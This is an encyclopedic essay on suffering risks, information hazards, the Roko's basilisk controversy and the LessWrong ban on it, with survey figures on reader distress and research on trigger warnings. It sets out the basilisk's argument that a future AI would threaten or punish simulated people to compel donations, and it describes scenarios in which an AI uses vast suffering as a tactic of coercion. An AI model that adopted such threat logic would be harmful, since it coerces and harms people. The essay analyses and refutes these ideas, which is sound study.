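# Information hazards, distress and the norms for discussing AI outcomes worse than extinction

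## Outcomes worse than extinction, and information that can do harm

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) risk, an outcome worse than extinction is a future that people judge to be worse than humanity dying out, usually because it contains vast suffering. People who work on AI risk discuss extinction openly but discuss these outcomes much less. Some of them have argued that this restraint is right, because such talk may distress readers, give AI systems or their users ideas for threats, or lead a few readers to violence. These arguments have produced a small set of discussion norms, which are written or unwritten rules about what people may say in public, how, and to whom.

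Much of the debate has taken place in and around a few organisations. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, in 2009. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group formerly called the Singularity Institute. The Effective Altruism Foundation, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The foundation and the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, are both mainly concerned with preventing suffering on a very large scale. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is a large American grantmaker that funds work on AI risk.

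### Suffering risks and extinction risks

The risk of an outcome worse than extinction is usually called an s-risk, short for "suffering risk". David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) defines s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means significant compared with the expected future suffering that people today could do something about.

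LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* still uses an older definition, in which an s-risk is a risk of intense suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Because that threshold is fixed, a large enough future could pass it while going very well. In a comment under the forum post *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, Gloor explained that the definition changed partly because of concerns about how readers took it. Under the older wording, a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants get a headache now and then could count as an s-risk. Readers had told him and his colleagues that this was off-putting, since it seemed to imply that someone ought to prevent the whole utopia. He also worried that it made s-risks in general look unimportant.

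S-risks overlap with existential risks, a category from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2002 he defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Althaus and Gloor object that this groups two very different things, the end of humanity and the creation of enormous suffering, and that people then use "existential risk" as if it meant extinction alone. The cases differ in whether humanity dies out and whether there is vast suffering. The table follows LessWrong's examples, all of which involve a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended.

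| | Vast suffering | No vast suffering |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity dies out** | An AI kills everyone, then runs simulations full of suffering alien civilisations | An AI kills everyone |
| **Humanity does not die out** | An AI fills the universe with minds that suffer severely | An AI keeps humans as pets, in tolerable conditions but with no prospect of anything more |

Both cells in the left-hand column are s-risks. The top left cell shows that an outcome can be worse than extinction even if no humans survive.

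Not every s-risk is an outcome worse than extinction. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. They count this as an s-risk because so many beings would suffer. But there would be ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one, and most people would presumably prefer that future to an empty universe. People might disagree if they hold a suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. The *Venn diagrams* post quotes a harder case from the Center on Long-Term Risk, in which the universe is one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Whether that is a triumph or a catastrophe depends on whether happiness in one place can make up for suffering in another, which forecasting can't settle.

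Yudkowsky uses a related term, hyperexistential risk. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, which he last revised in 2017, applies it to any AI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Bostrom had already used the phrase "hyperexistential catastrophe", which the EA Forum's *Hellish existential catastrophe* traces to a talk he gave in 2014. Yudkowsky worries about designs that a small change could make disastrous. Suppose engineers could write down everything humans value as a mathematical function, V, and build an AI to maximise it. An AI that maximises −V would differ by a single sign, and would pursue whatever humans most want to avoid. He advises keeping early systems well away from such designs, for instance by never giving them a full description of human values.

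LessWrong's page suggests that all s-risks are arguably hyperexistential. That looks wrong for the future with 10³⁵ happy beings, unless one already holds a strongly suffering-focused view. The two terms are best kept separate, because an s-risk is defined by the amount of suffering and a hyperexistential risk by whether the outcome as a whole is worse than death.

### How such outcomes could come about

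Writers on the subject usually give three routes. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, covers all of them.

In a conflict scenario, AI systems with different goals fail to compromise, and one creates suffering as a tactic even though none of them wants suffering for its own sake. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes the same scenario in a war between any powerful parties, where one side threatens a worst-case outcome to make the other yield.

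Malice could lead to an outcome worse than extinction only if a person or an AI that wanted others to suffer, out of cruelty or a wish to punish, gained lasting control over powerful technology.

Accidents come in two kinds. An AI that is indifferent to suffering may produce it as a by-product, for example by running scientific simulations so detailed that the creatures inside them can feel. In a "near miss", developers almost succeed in teaching an AI to care about suffering, but a late error reverses that concern. DiGiovanni gives a small real example from 2019, when OpenAI developers tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly and a bug made it maximise such text instead. An AI with no notion of suffering could hardly fail in this way, so DiGiovanni warns that partial progress on alignment might raise the risk of a near miss.

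DiGiovanni judges the worst s-risks to be much less likely than human extinction. Yudkowsky calls hyperexistential catastrophe "a much smaller target" because most goals an AI might have would lead it to kill people rather than do something worse to them.

### Information hazards

People who argue for restraint use terms from Bostrom (2011). *Information Hazards* defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, when that information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper names about thirty types but does not try to estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. Three of the types matter most here.

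An *idea hazard* is a general idea that is dangerous even without technical detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which, at the right time, may have been all the guidance a capable physicist needed.

An *attention hazard* arises when somebody draws attention to an idea that is already public. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm, and a defender who publishes a long, worried discussion of one weakness does part of that search for him. Bostrom uses this point to answer the common claim that information can do no further damage once it is on the internet.

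A *psychological reaction hazard* arises when information makes the person who receives it sad, disappointed or otherwise worse off, even if no adversary is involved. Bostrom describes a dying mother whose son has been killed in a distant war. If the letter reporting his death reaches her in time, she spends her last days in despair instead of dying in peace. He adds that it might still be better for her to know, all things considered.

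He also lists an *evocation hazard*, the risk that a vivid description can set off mental states that a dry account of the same event would not. This suggests that a writer on a subject like this one can sometimes lower the risk by describing events less vividly, without leaving out any of the content.

Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing. He warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because people infer that a secret must be valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, by his account a rather dull book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

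Bostrom's definition covers only true information, and his paper explicitly leaves aside the harm that false information does. The definition may therefore be a poor fit for one of the best-known supposed hazards in this area, Roko's basilisk, a 2010 argument that a future AI might punish people who knew of it and did not help to create it. If the argument is mistaken, a reader distressed by it is suffering from a false belief.

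The paper itself contains a possible way around this. Bostrom imagines Bob, who does whatever a certain scripture commands and doesn't yet know that it commands him to drink sea water. The command is bad, but it is *true* that the scripture contains it, and learning this truth harms Bob. Similarly, one could say it is true that somebody once proposed the basilisk. But any falsehood can become "true information" this way once someone has uttered it, so the condition that information be true would rule out nothing. This workaround is more plausible for a reader who, like Bob, already holds the unusual beliefs that make the argument persuasive.

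People often use "information hazard" without Bostrom's condition that the information be true. An editor of the EA Forum's *Information hazard* entry replaced an earlier definition that left this condition out. People who use the term this loosely for a frightening argument imply, to a reader who knows Bostrom's definition, that the argument is sound.

### Three routes from a text to a harm

Bostrom classifies information hazards by how the information is conveyed and by the kind of harm it does. For the dispute over outcomes worse than extinction, a more useful question is how published information comes to harm someone.

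The most direct harm is to readers, who may be frightened or depressed by reading about a future full of suffering. Bostrom calls this a psychological reaction hazard, and vivid description makes it worse, which is an example of what he calls an evocation hazard. The harm grows with the size of the audience, but readers can avoid it if they are warned. Bostrom recommends choosing the format and context of information carefully for some other hazards, such as distraction, and the same advice applies here.

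Information can also cause harm through what a reader does. Someone who becomes convinced that a future worse than extinction is coming may conclude that almost anything is permissible to stop it. A single such reader can be enough to harm other people, who never chose to read the material. Bostrom's closest category is the *ideological hazard*, in which information combines with false beliefs or incomplete knowledge to send a person in a bad direction. Concern about this kind of harm motivated the 2019 guidelines on discussing the long-term future, two linked documents, one by the Effective Altruism Foundation and one by Nick Beckstead. For some ideological hazards, Bostrom suggests supplying more information, because the danger comes from incomplete knowledge. This is a reason to write carefully and completely, and it weighs somewhat against silence.

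The last route to harm is that an AI system or an extorter learns the idea and uses it. A would-be extorter may never have considered that the prospect of vast suffering would make a powerful threat, and a public discussion could supply the idea or make it more prominent. A text might also do harm by informing the target, since, as Bostrom points out, a blackmailer can do nothing with a target who is unaware of the threat. He classes this as a *commitment hazard*, in which learning something weakens a person's ability to stick to a course of action. A content warning helps with neither problem, since an extorter has no reason to heed it.

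These routes need different precautions, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. Finding that many readers had been badly upset, for example, would not help us judge whether anyone had learned to make threats.

### The question of distortion

Whatever harm the norms prevent, they may also make people worse at judging how likely s-risks are. Few people can work this out for themselves, so they rely on what others have published. If writers hold back one kind of argument, readers see only filtered evidence, which is evidence that someone has selected before passing it on. A newcomer who finds a hundred essays on extinction and two on s-risks may reasonably infer from the ratio how experts rank the two dangers, even though it partly reflects decisions about what to publish.

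The silence could have other causes, though. Althaus and Gloor wrote in 2016 that these scenarios are "rarely discussed and often underestimated", and they proposed mostly psychological causes: people avoid thinking about horrors, overrate the chance of good outcomes, and find it easier to work for their own and their families' survival than for strange minds in the distant future. Serious researchers may also avoid a topic that attracts cranks for fear of looking like cranks themselves, which Bostrom calls a *signaling hazard* in his typology. And the topic may get little attention because it deserves little, if the outcomes are very improbable or nobody knows how to prevent them.

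Any of these would produce the same thin literature, so counting essays can't distinguish between them. Judging the effect of the discussion norms requires knowing whether researchers and funders would give outcomes worse than extinction a different weight today if the norms had never existed.

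## Roko's basilisk and the ban on discussing it, 2010 to 2015

On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted the argument now known as Roko's basilisk. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the topic for about five years. The argument fails for several separate reasons and few LessWrong users seem to have accepted it, but it became famous, largely because of the ban.

### What Roko argued

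*Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, gives a detailed timeline. RationalWiki is a sceptics' website whose editors are openly hostile to LessWrong. According to the article, Roko was an intern at the Singularity Institute when he wrote the basilisk post. The day before, he had written about the institute's donors, some of whom had partners threatening to leave them over how much they gave away. The new post offered these donors a way out of that conflict and presented the future AI as another source of pressure on them.

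The argument assumed an AI designed to follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if their values had time to mature. Yudkowsky had proposed this design for a safe AI and had since called it obsolete, but people still discussed it as a plan in 2010. Such an AI would be benevolent, and it would have reason to prefer that it had existed sooner, because about 150,000 people die every day and it could have saved many of them.

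Such an AI can't act before it exists, but people in 2010 could try to predict its behaviour. Roko suggested that it might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about existential risks but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. Donors who foresaw this would give more, so the AI would arrive earlier. If the people it meant to punish had died by then, it could punish simulations of them instead.

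A threat has no influence on somebody who has never thought of it. Roko argued that the AI would concentrate on people who had considered his argument, since they had the best chance of working out how it would behave. If he was right, reading the post put the reader in danger. The name "basilisk" alludes to this danger, since in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT" a basilisk is an image that harms anyone who looks at it.

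Roko proposed buying a lottery ticket as a way out. He relied on an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality. A donor who bought a ticket and firmly resolved to give away any winnings would win in one of those branches and so meet the AI's demand there.

The weakest-looking step in the argument is the claim that a future punishment can affect a present donation. To support it, Roko drew on Yudkowsky's work on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The standard puzzle is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing.

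Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, a player chooses the act with the best effects while treating the other player's choice as fixed. The player therefore defects, which earns $15 instead of $10 if the other player cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other player defects. If the opponent is an exact copy of the player, both will make the same choice, so they will get either $10 each or $1 each. Causal decision theory still recommends defecting, which leaves each with $1. Yudkowsky proposed *timeless decision theory* for such cases. An agent that follows it takes into account that its copy will choose as it does, so it cooperates and gets $10, even though neither choice causes the other.

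If two choices can be linked without one causing the other, the link might hold across centuries. Suppose Alice lives now, Bob is an AI that will exist later, and Alice has a complete copy of Bob's program. She learns from it that Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. If she is certain that Bob will exist, she seems to have a reason to pay him before anyone has built him. This would be an acausal threat, a supposed threat between agents who cannot communicate and can only reason about each other. Roko put the donors in Alice's place and the AI in Bob's.

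Roko offered this as a reason *against* building such an AI. Rob Bensinger, in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), reprinted an exchange from the original thread that leaves little doubt about his position. A commenter named Gerard pointed out that threats of torture were more likely to bring an angry mob to the institute's gates than to raise money for it. Roko agreed and said he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted the institute to replace coherent extrapolated volition with a design that could not punish people who were reducing existential risk.

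### Why the argument fails

Punishing people uses resources, so an AI would adopt a policy of punishment only if it gained more from the policy than it lost. Let *B* be the value to the AI of one more person's help, *c* the expected loss from carrying out the punishment, and *p* the amount by which a real policy of punishing raises the chance that the person helps. The AI gains overall only if *pB* > *c*. The main objections to Roko's argument can all be read as reasons to think that *p* is zero or very close to it.

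Many LessWrong commenters objected in 2010 that punishment would waste the AI's resources. By the time the AI exists, people have either helped it or not, and punishing them cannot change that. Yudkowsky regarded this as the most obvious problem with the argument but did not think it settled the matter, because the objection relies on causal decision theory. Anyone who believes that two copies of the same agent should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma has already rejected the principle behind the objection.

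A person can also refuse to respond to threats. If the AI can predict that someone will ignore a threat, it gains nothing by making one. Yudkowsky has illustrated the general strategy with a game in which two people must agree on how to split $10 or both get nothing. Suppose he thinks $5 each is fair and the other player insists on $6. He would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then get slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, and would have done better to ask for the fair share. No one has yet proved either that an ideal agent would resist all acausal threats or that agents following theories like Yudkowsky's would give in to them.

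I think the objection from missing knowledge is the hardest to answer, because it holds under either decision theory and requires no strength of will.

Alice could respond to Bob only because she had his program. No human has the program of a future superintelligence, or anything close to it, so a donor cannot tell an AI that would really punish her from one that would let her believe so and save the resources. What the AI actually does therefore cannot affect her behaviour, which depends on what she believes, and *p* is again zero. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become the target of such a threat even if they tried.

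Some objections apply only to Roko's version. Torturing people for not donating contradicts ordinary human values, so an AI that followed those values would not do it. Yudkowsky put the probability of an AI doing this at about zero, and said that if he ever expected a design to behave this way, he would build a different one. RationalWiki points out that simulating a dead person accurately would take an enormous amount of information, most of which would no longer exist. Even if the AI could do it, the threat would only move people who regard a simulation of themselves as themselves.

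### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky replied in the thread, partly in capital letters, and called Roko an idiot. He told readers not to think in detail about superintelligences that might threaten them, because only such thinking could give a superintelligence a motive to carry out the threat. He said he was banning the post because it might cause nightmares and might supply that motive. According to RationalWiki, he removed the post and the whole discussion within four hours. Roko then deleted his other posts and left the site. He came back briefly some months later and wrote that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas".

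To outsiders, Yudkowsky seemed to believe the argument. He denied this on Reddit in 2014, and wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He said he had never thought Roko's version was right, but had worried that some unknown variant might work. Since no variant could benefit readers, he saw no reason to keep any of them on the site. He was also indignant that Roko had posted the idea publicly while apparently thinking it was dangerous.

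Yudkowsky's 2010 comments partly support his later account. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to dwell on such threats knew enough to be at risk, and he was not sure that he knew enough himself. In the deletion notice he said he hoped the claims were false. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do "extremely evil things". He evidently took some version of the danger seriously, and readers at the time could not have known that he meant a different version from Roko's.

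Roko had drawn on a garbled form of work by a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford. Later in 2010, the researcher defended the motive for deleting the post. He thought there was a small chance that information of this kind could do serious harm, so reading it was not worth the risk for most people. But he called the deletion a clear mistake because it led more people to read and worry about the post.

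Bensinger thinks Yudkowsky's strategy was bad whether or not the argument could be repaired. If someone might have repaired it, Yudkowsky should not have drawn attention to it by scolding its author in public. If no one could, continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real information hazards.

### The 2012 deletion policy

Two years later, Yudkowsky announced written moderation rules in *Meta deletion policy* (2012), describing them as an attempt to codify the informal rules he had been using. One commenter noticed that the clause on information hazards specifically said "not mental health reasons". This was hard to reconcile with the 2010 deletion notice, in which Yudkowsky had written that psychological harm to readers was enough by itself to justify the deletion.

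Another commenter suggested reconciling the two by noting that a true basilisk would be dangerous even to a perfectly healthy and rational reader, so the information-hazard clause could cover it without any appeal to mental health. But the policy also allowed moderators to delete "Topics we have asked people to stop discussing", a clause that a third user observed made the others more or less redundant. Under it, Yudkowsky could keep the ban in place without showing that the basilisk was an information hazard.

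The policy also gave a real example of how repeating something harmful can spread the harm, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* with flashing lights that could set off seizures. According to the policy, 685 children went to hospital, and most of them had seen the flashes in news reports about the episode. Several commenters could find no support for the claim about news reports. One quoted an account in which 618 children had gone to hospital before the evening news replayed the sequence. Its author blamed mass hysteria for many of the cases.

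LessWrong's moderators later took a narrower view of what to remove. In *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong’s Infohazard Policies* (2020), Ben Pace explained why he would not delete a post criticising the American public health authorities during the coronavirus outbreak. He would remove only things like designs for a pathogen that could kill millions, and even then he would first move the post back to the author's private drafts and talk to the author. He argued that a forum has to let people argue for false conclusions, even though these can harm people too. If Yudkowsky had followed this procedure in 2010, far fewer people would probably have heard of Roko's post.

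### How the ban spread the argument

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the affair to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor took Yudkowsky's reaction as proof that the site's members believed the argument. The passage grew into a separate article, which was the main source on the subject for several years because users could not discuss the subject on LessWrong.

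Some users fought the ban. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, waitingforgodel promised a website that would record posts that moderators deleted, and an email or phone call in protest at each deletion. RationalWiki describes a similar plan, in which a user tried to end the ban by threatening to write to right-wing bloggers in the hope of getting harmful regulation passed, which would slightly raise existential risk. Yudkowsky did not give in to the threat, which was consistent with his own advice.

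The story reached a wider public in 2014. That June, a MetaFilter user copied passages from RationalWiki's article into a post titled *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014). A month later, David Auerbach's article in the magazine *Slate*, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", described LessWrong's users as "freaked out" by the basilisk. Bensinger objects that Auerbach never established how many of them believed the argument, if any did. The writer Gwern, a LessWrong user, reported that only a few seemed to take it very seriously.

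The webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk later that year, and Yudkowsky complained on Reddit about RationalWiki's coverage. In the LessWrong thread *Todays xkcd*, one user conceded that RationalWiki might have misrepresented the argument, but thought that Yudkowsky, after years of censoring the topic on his own site, was not entitled to complain about where people learned of it.

In October 2015 Bensinger announced that the ban was no longer in effect and pointed readers to a new LessWrong wiki page. He put much of the blame for the myths on the site's moderation. He also corrected a common mistake about the argument. Journalists had retold it as a demand that people work for the AI or suffer, but Roko had meant it as a reason not to build the AI. Bensinger found no example of anyone using the argument to raise money. RationalWiki's editors still introduce it as a reason to give financial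 support, although they acknowledge later in the article that Roko was partly trying to expose a flaw in coherent extrapolated volition.

People often cite the affair as an example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. The description fits, but one case doesn't show how often censorship fails. A commenter on Bensinger's post pointed out that nobody hears about the cases where it works, and gave the example of a technology forum on Reddit where a program removed every post about the carmaker Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky, by contrast, publicly denounced Roko's post, deleted it after many people had read it, and kept the ban in place while outsiders wrote about it.

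### Did the affair make researchers avoid s-risks?

Direct testimony that this episode taught people who work on AI risk to keep quiet about s-risks is hard to find. Roko regretted his involvement, but his regret was about having learned the whole set of ideas that led to it, including transhumanism and superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that he was reluctant even to explain why the argument fails, in case somebody found a way to repair it. He already held that view when he deleted the post, so he can't have formed it because of the affair.

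The clearest case of self-censorship comes from the 2012 discussion of the deletion policy. One participant wanted to explain why Roko's basilisk was not dangerous to a rational person, said that the censorship prevented an interesting debate, and then stopped because of the existing rules. The ban silenced someone who was trying to reassure people. However, that person was discussing the basilisk on LessWrong, where the ban applied, and none of these people reports avoiding the broader subject of s-risks.

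The claim that wariness spread from the basilisk to s-risks in general is therefore an inference from the order of events, and some later events count against it. Althaus and Gloor published their case for reducing s-risks in 2016, the year after the ban ended, and attributed the neglect of the subject mostly to psychological causes. Yudkowsky was writing publicly about hyperexistential risk by 2017. Still, the lack of testimony does not rule the effect out, because a researcher who quietly decided to work on something else would have left no statement.

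The affair may have done more damage through publicity than through fear. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* introduced the basilisk to general readers through a celebrity romance. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* includes a picture caption saying that readers who know about the basilisk are at risk from it, and describes the thought experiment as "briefly banned", although the ban lasted five years. The anthropologist Beth Singler studied the basilisk as a form of implicit religion in *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* (2018). It is probably the only argument about an AI causing suffering on purpose that many people outside the field have met.

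A scientist who raises s-risks may have to explain that she does not mean the basilisk, and may prefer not to raise them. It is unknown how many have made that choice, and the strangeness of the idea may also have attracted some people to the field. The basilisk is a poor guide to s-risks because it depends on a disputed decision theory and on knowledge that no human has. Other s-risks require neither, such as an AI that runs simulations full of suffering creatures, or one that pursues the reverse of human values because of a programming error. Refuting Roko's argument does not make such accidents less likely.

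## The case for silence to protect readers from distress

The strongest case for silence starts from the fact that most people soon forget a disturbing argument, but a few may be unable to stop thinking about it. Someone who publishes an argument about an outcome worse than extinction cannot tell in advance which readers will suffer, and the readers usually can't either.

Most readers also gain little from learning that a future AI might create vast suffering, because they usually can't do anything about it, whereas someone who learns that a medicine is contaminated can stop taking it. The exceptions are the few who might research the problem or fund the research. An author could send the argument to them privately, which would keep much of the benefit and avoid most of the harm.

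Readers also cannot give informed consent to hearing a distressing idea, because they would have to know the idea to decide whether to hear it. A surgical patient, by contrast, can hear the operation described and refuse it before it happens.

Suppose 10,000 people read a post, ten of them suffer badly for months, and ten others learn something they can use. If the author could have written directly to the ten who benefit, publication has to bring some further benefit that outweighs the distress of the ten who suffer. The most obvious candidate is reaching useful readers whom nobody could identify beforehand, since people who work on s-risks had to hear about them somewhere first.

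The strength of the case depends on how many readers suffer badly and on whether silence protects them better than a milder precaution would. The evidence on both points is thin and mostly concerns Roko's basilisk, which is an unusual example because it threatens the reader personally. Most s-risks threaten other beings, many of which do not exist yet. Fear for oneself and despair about the future may well affect different people.

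### The "nervous breakdowns" claim

The most dramatic claim of harm is that Roko's post gave readers nervous breakdowns. In 2021, LessWrong users argued about Wikipedia's claim that Yudkowsky had said the basilisk "caused some readers to have nervous breakdowns". A former Wikipedia administrator checked the three sources cited for this claim and did not find it in any of them.

The administrator thought it had come from an *Observer* article that Wikipedia's editors cited elsewhere on the page. The article had reported a rumour that moderators removed the discussion after one reader had a nervous breakdown. The rumour seemed to distort Roko's written statement that one person at the Singularity Institute was severely worried by the idea and had "terrible nightmares".

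As the story was retold, one person's nightmares became a reader's breakdown and then several readers' breakdowns, and a rumour became a statement by Yudkowsky. Even the original remark is second-hand, since Roko was describing somebody else's experience.

Another user defended the sentence, arguing that nobody had produced a specific denial from Yudkowsky that would meet Wikipedia's standards of evidence. The administrator replied that editors need good evidence to add a claim to an encyclopedia, not to remove it. A third user said that Yudkowsky had acted because of the information hazard itself, not because readers were emotionally brittle.

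The administrator was right about the breakdowns, since nobody in the dispute produced evidence that any reader had one. The third user's account is incomplete because Yudkowsky's deletion notice also gave psychological harm to readers as a reason.

### The 2016 LessWrong survey

The most detailed figures on distress come from a survey of LessWrong's readers. According to the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, it ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016 and had 3,083 respondents. The "diaspora" were people who had moved from LessWrong to related blogs and forums. The organisers asked about the basilisk for the first time, and roughly 1,500 to 2,100 people answered each of the main questions about it.

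Of those who answered, 1,521 people (73.2%) knew what the basilisk was and another 158 (7.6%) had heard of it. Of those who said whether Roko's argument was correct, 75 (5.1%) thought it was, 339 (23.1%) accepted it but thought its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 1,055 (71.8%) rejected it.

Anxiety was more common than belief. In answer to a question about whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk, 142 people (8.8%) said yes, and another 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worried about everything. At the time of the survey, 29 people (1.8%) were currently worrying about it, plus 60 (3.7%) who again said that they worried about everything. Respondents also gave the longest time they had spent worrying:

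| Longest time spent worrying | Respondents | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| A few seconds or a minute | 535 | 35.2% |
| An hour | 176 | 11.6% |
| One to three days | 68 | 4.5% |
| A week | 12 | 0.8% |
| One to three months | 7 | 0.5% |
| Nine months or more | 6 | 0.4% |

Only 331 people reported any anxiety, but 804 said how long they had worried. Some of the 804 presumably counted thinking about the argument as worrying about it.

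The organisers' summary also understates how long people worried. They wrote that 93.8% of the people who had worried did so for no more than an hour, but that percentage includes everyone who had never worried. Without them, the figure is 711 out of 804, or 88%.

The case for silence depends mostly on the last two rows of the table. Thirteen people, or 0.9%, said they had worried for a month or longer. If the same proportion held for every audience, a post with 10,000 readers would leave about 86 of them worrying for at least a month, which would be a serious harm.

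The survey is least reliable for these people. In most large surveys a few respondents give absurd answers as a joke or by accident, so thirteen false answers out of 1,518 would not be surprising. One of the organisers suspected that some of the 75 believers had answered this way, and regretted not including an absurd control question. Eight of the 75 had said they did not know what the basilisk was.

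The survey could also have undercounted people distressed by the basilisk, because participation was voluntary and anyone badly frightened might have left the community years before. Eight people skipped the basilisk section but answered the question on depression that followed it, which suggests that few respondents avoided the subject. That count doesn't cover people who never opened the survey.

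Respondents with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) were much more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk. Autistic respondents were also more likely to have felt anxious about it, but by a smaller margin. Respondents as a whole reported more depression than the general population. Some respondents had diagnosed themselves, but the results are still a reason to think that a writer addressing this community has more vulnerable readers than usual.

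### Worrying about an argument one rejects

The editor who started RationalWiki's separate article on the basilisk said they had received emails from LessWrong readers who were obsessing over the idea even though they knew it was silly. These readers could not discuss it on LessWrong because of the ban.

Other users described a milder reaction to fiction. One had always thought hell was extremely unlikely to exist, but felt as though the probability had gone up after reading the description of it in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. Another thought the basilisk was ridiculous but still found Iain M. Banks's *Surface Detail*, a novel about simulated hells, fairly disturbing.

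These are anecdotes, but they are consistent with the survey, in which over four times as many people reported anxiety as fully accepted the argument. If people can be distressed by something they don't believe, proving it false may not be enough to calm them. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard requires the information to be true, but that requirement would then make little difference to someone in distress.

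In the same discussion, a user guessed that perhaps fewer than ten people believed the basilisk, while more avoided it just in case because of how Yudkowsky had reacted. His reaction could plausibly have had this effect. When a respected expert bans a topic, readers have a reason to think it is dangerous, and the ban stops them from asking anyone whether it is.

### Content warnings and opt-in reading

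A content warning seems like a simple way to let readers choose what to read. Psychologists have run many experiments on warnings, but they used other upsetting material, such as unpleasant photographs and passages about violence, so their results apply to s-risks only by analogy.

Victoria Bridgland, Payton Jones and Benjamin Bellet combined the results of twelve studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (2023). According to *Trigger warnings*, an article on the mental health research website The Mental Elf, the typical design was to randomly assign participants to receive a warning or not, usually in a single session, and measure most reactions immediately afterwards.

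Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, a summary on an Australian suicide-prevention website, reports the effects in the table below, which come from an early version of the analysis from 2022. The effect size *d* is the difference between the average results with and without a warning, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

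| Outcome | Effect of a warning (*d*) | Confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Distress after seeing the material | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoiding the material | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Distress after the warning but before the material | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Understanding the material | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

Only the interval for distress before exposure to the material excludes zero. Warnings made people more anxious while they waited and did not make them feel better afterwards. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*, the published result on later distress came from nine studies, and the results on avoidance and on distress beforehand came from five each. Bridgland and her colleagues called the findings on avoidance mixed, since warnings sometimes made people more likely to engage with the material.

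Most of the samples included trauma survivors, so the lack of benefit can't be explained by testing only people with nothing to fear. However, the participants were mainly Western adults, and the researchers measured only short-term reactions, so they would have missed a reader who felt fine in the laboratory and then thought about an idea for months.

Other researchers have looked at how many people decline upsetting material when they can:

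- Kimble, Flack and colleagues (2021), in *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature*, offered 355 students a choice between a distressing passage and a harmless one. More than 96% read the distressing passage.
- In the two studies in *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* (2022), which concerned the screens that Instagram places over sensitive images, 80% to 85% of participants wanted to uncover a screened image or chose to do so.
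- Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes a study in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning went on to view the content, mostly out of curiosity.

In the last two studies, vulnerable participants were no more likely than others to stay away. In the diary study, the vulnerable participants included people with higher levels of post-traumatic stress, anxiety or depression.

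These figures do not show that warnings make people look, because most participants might have looked anyway. Bridgland, who led the diary study, suspects that warnings sometimes do, since many are so short and vague that people want to find out what they are missing.

This makes the problem of consent harder to solve. A vague warning arouses curiosity, while a precise one may already give the idea away.

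How well a warning works depends on the idea. A warning that an article discusses futures with vast suffering, and that some people find the subject depressing, is informative and unlikely to distress anyone by itself. With Roko's basilisk, the upsetting part is a specific argument, so a warning that leaves the argument out has to be vague. Adding that the idea could endanger the reader would make the warning worse, because it would repeat the claim that frightened people.

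Opt-in reading, in which an author puts disturbing material on a separate page behind a clear link, has the same weakness, because most people who notice the link will probably follow it. But it protects people who came to the site for something else better than a warning at the top of a front-page post does. Many of the people who saw Roko's post presumably had no particular interest in threats from AI.

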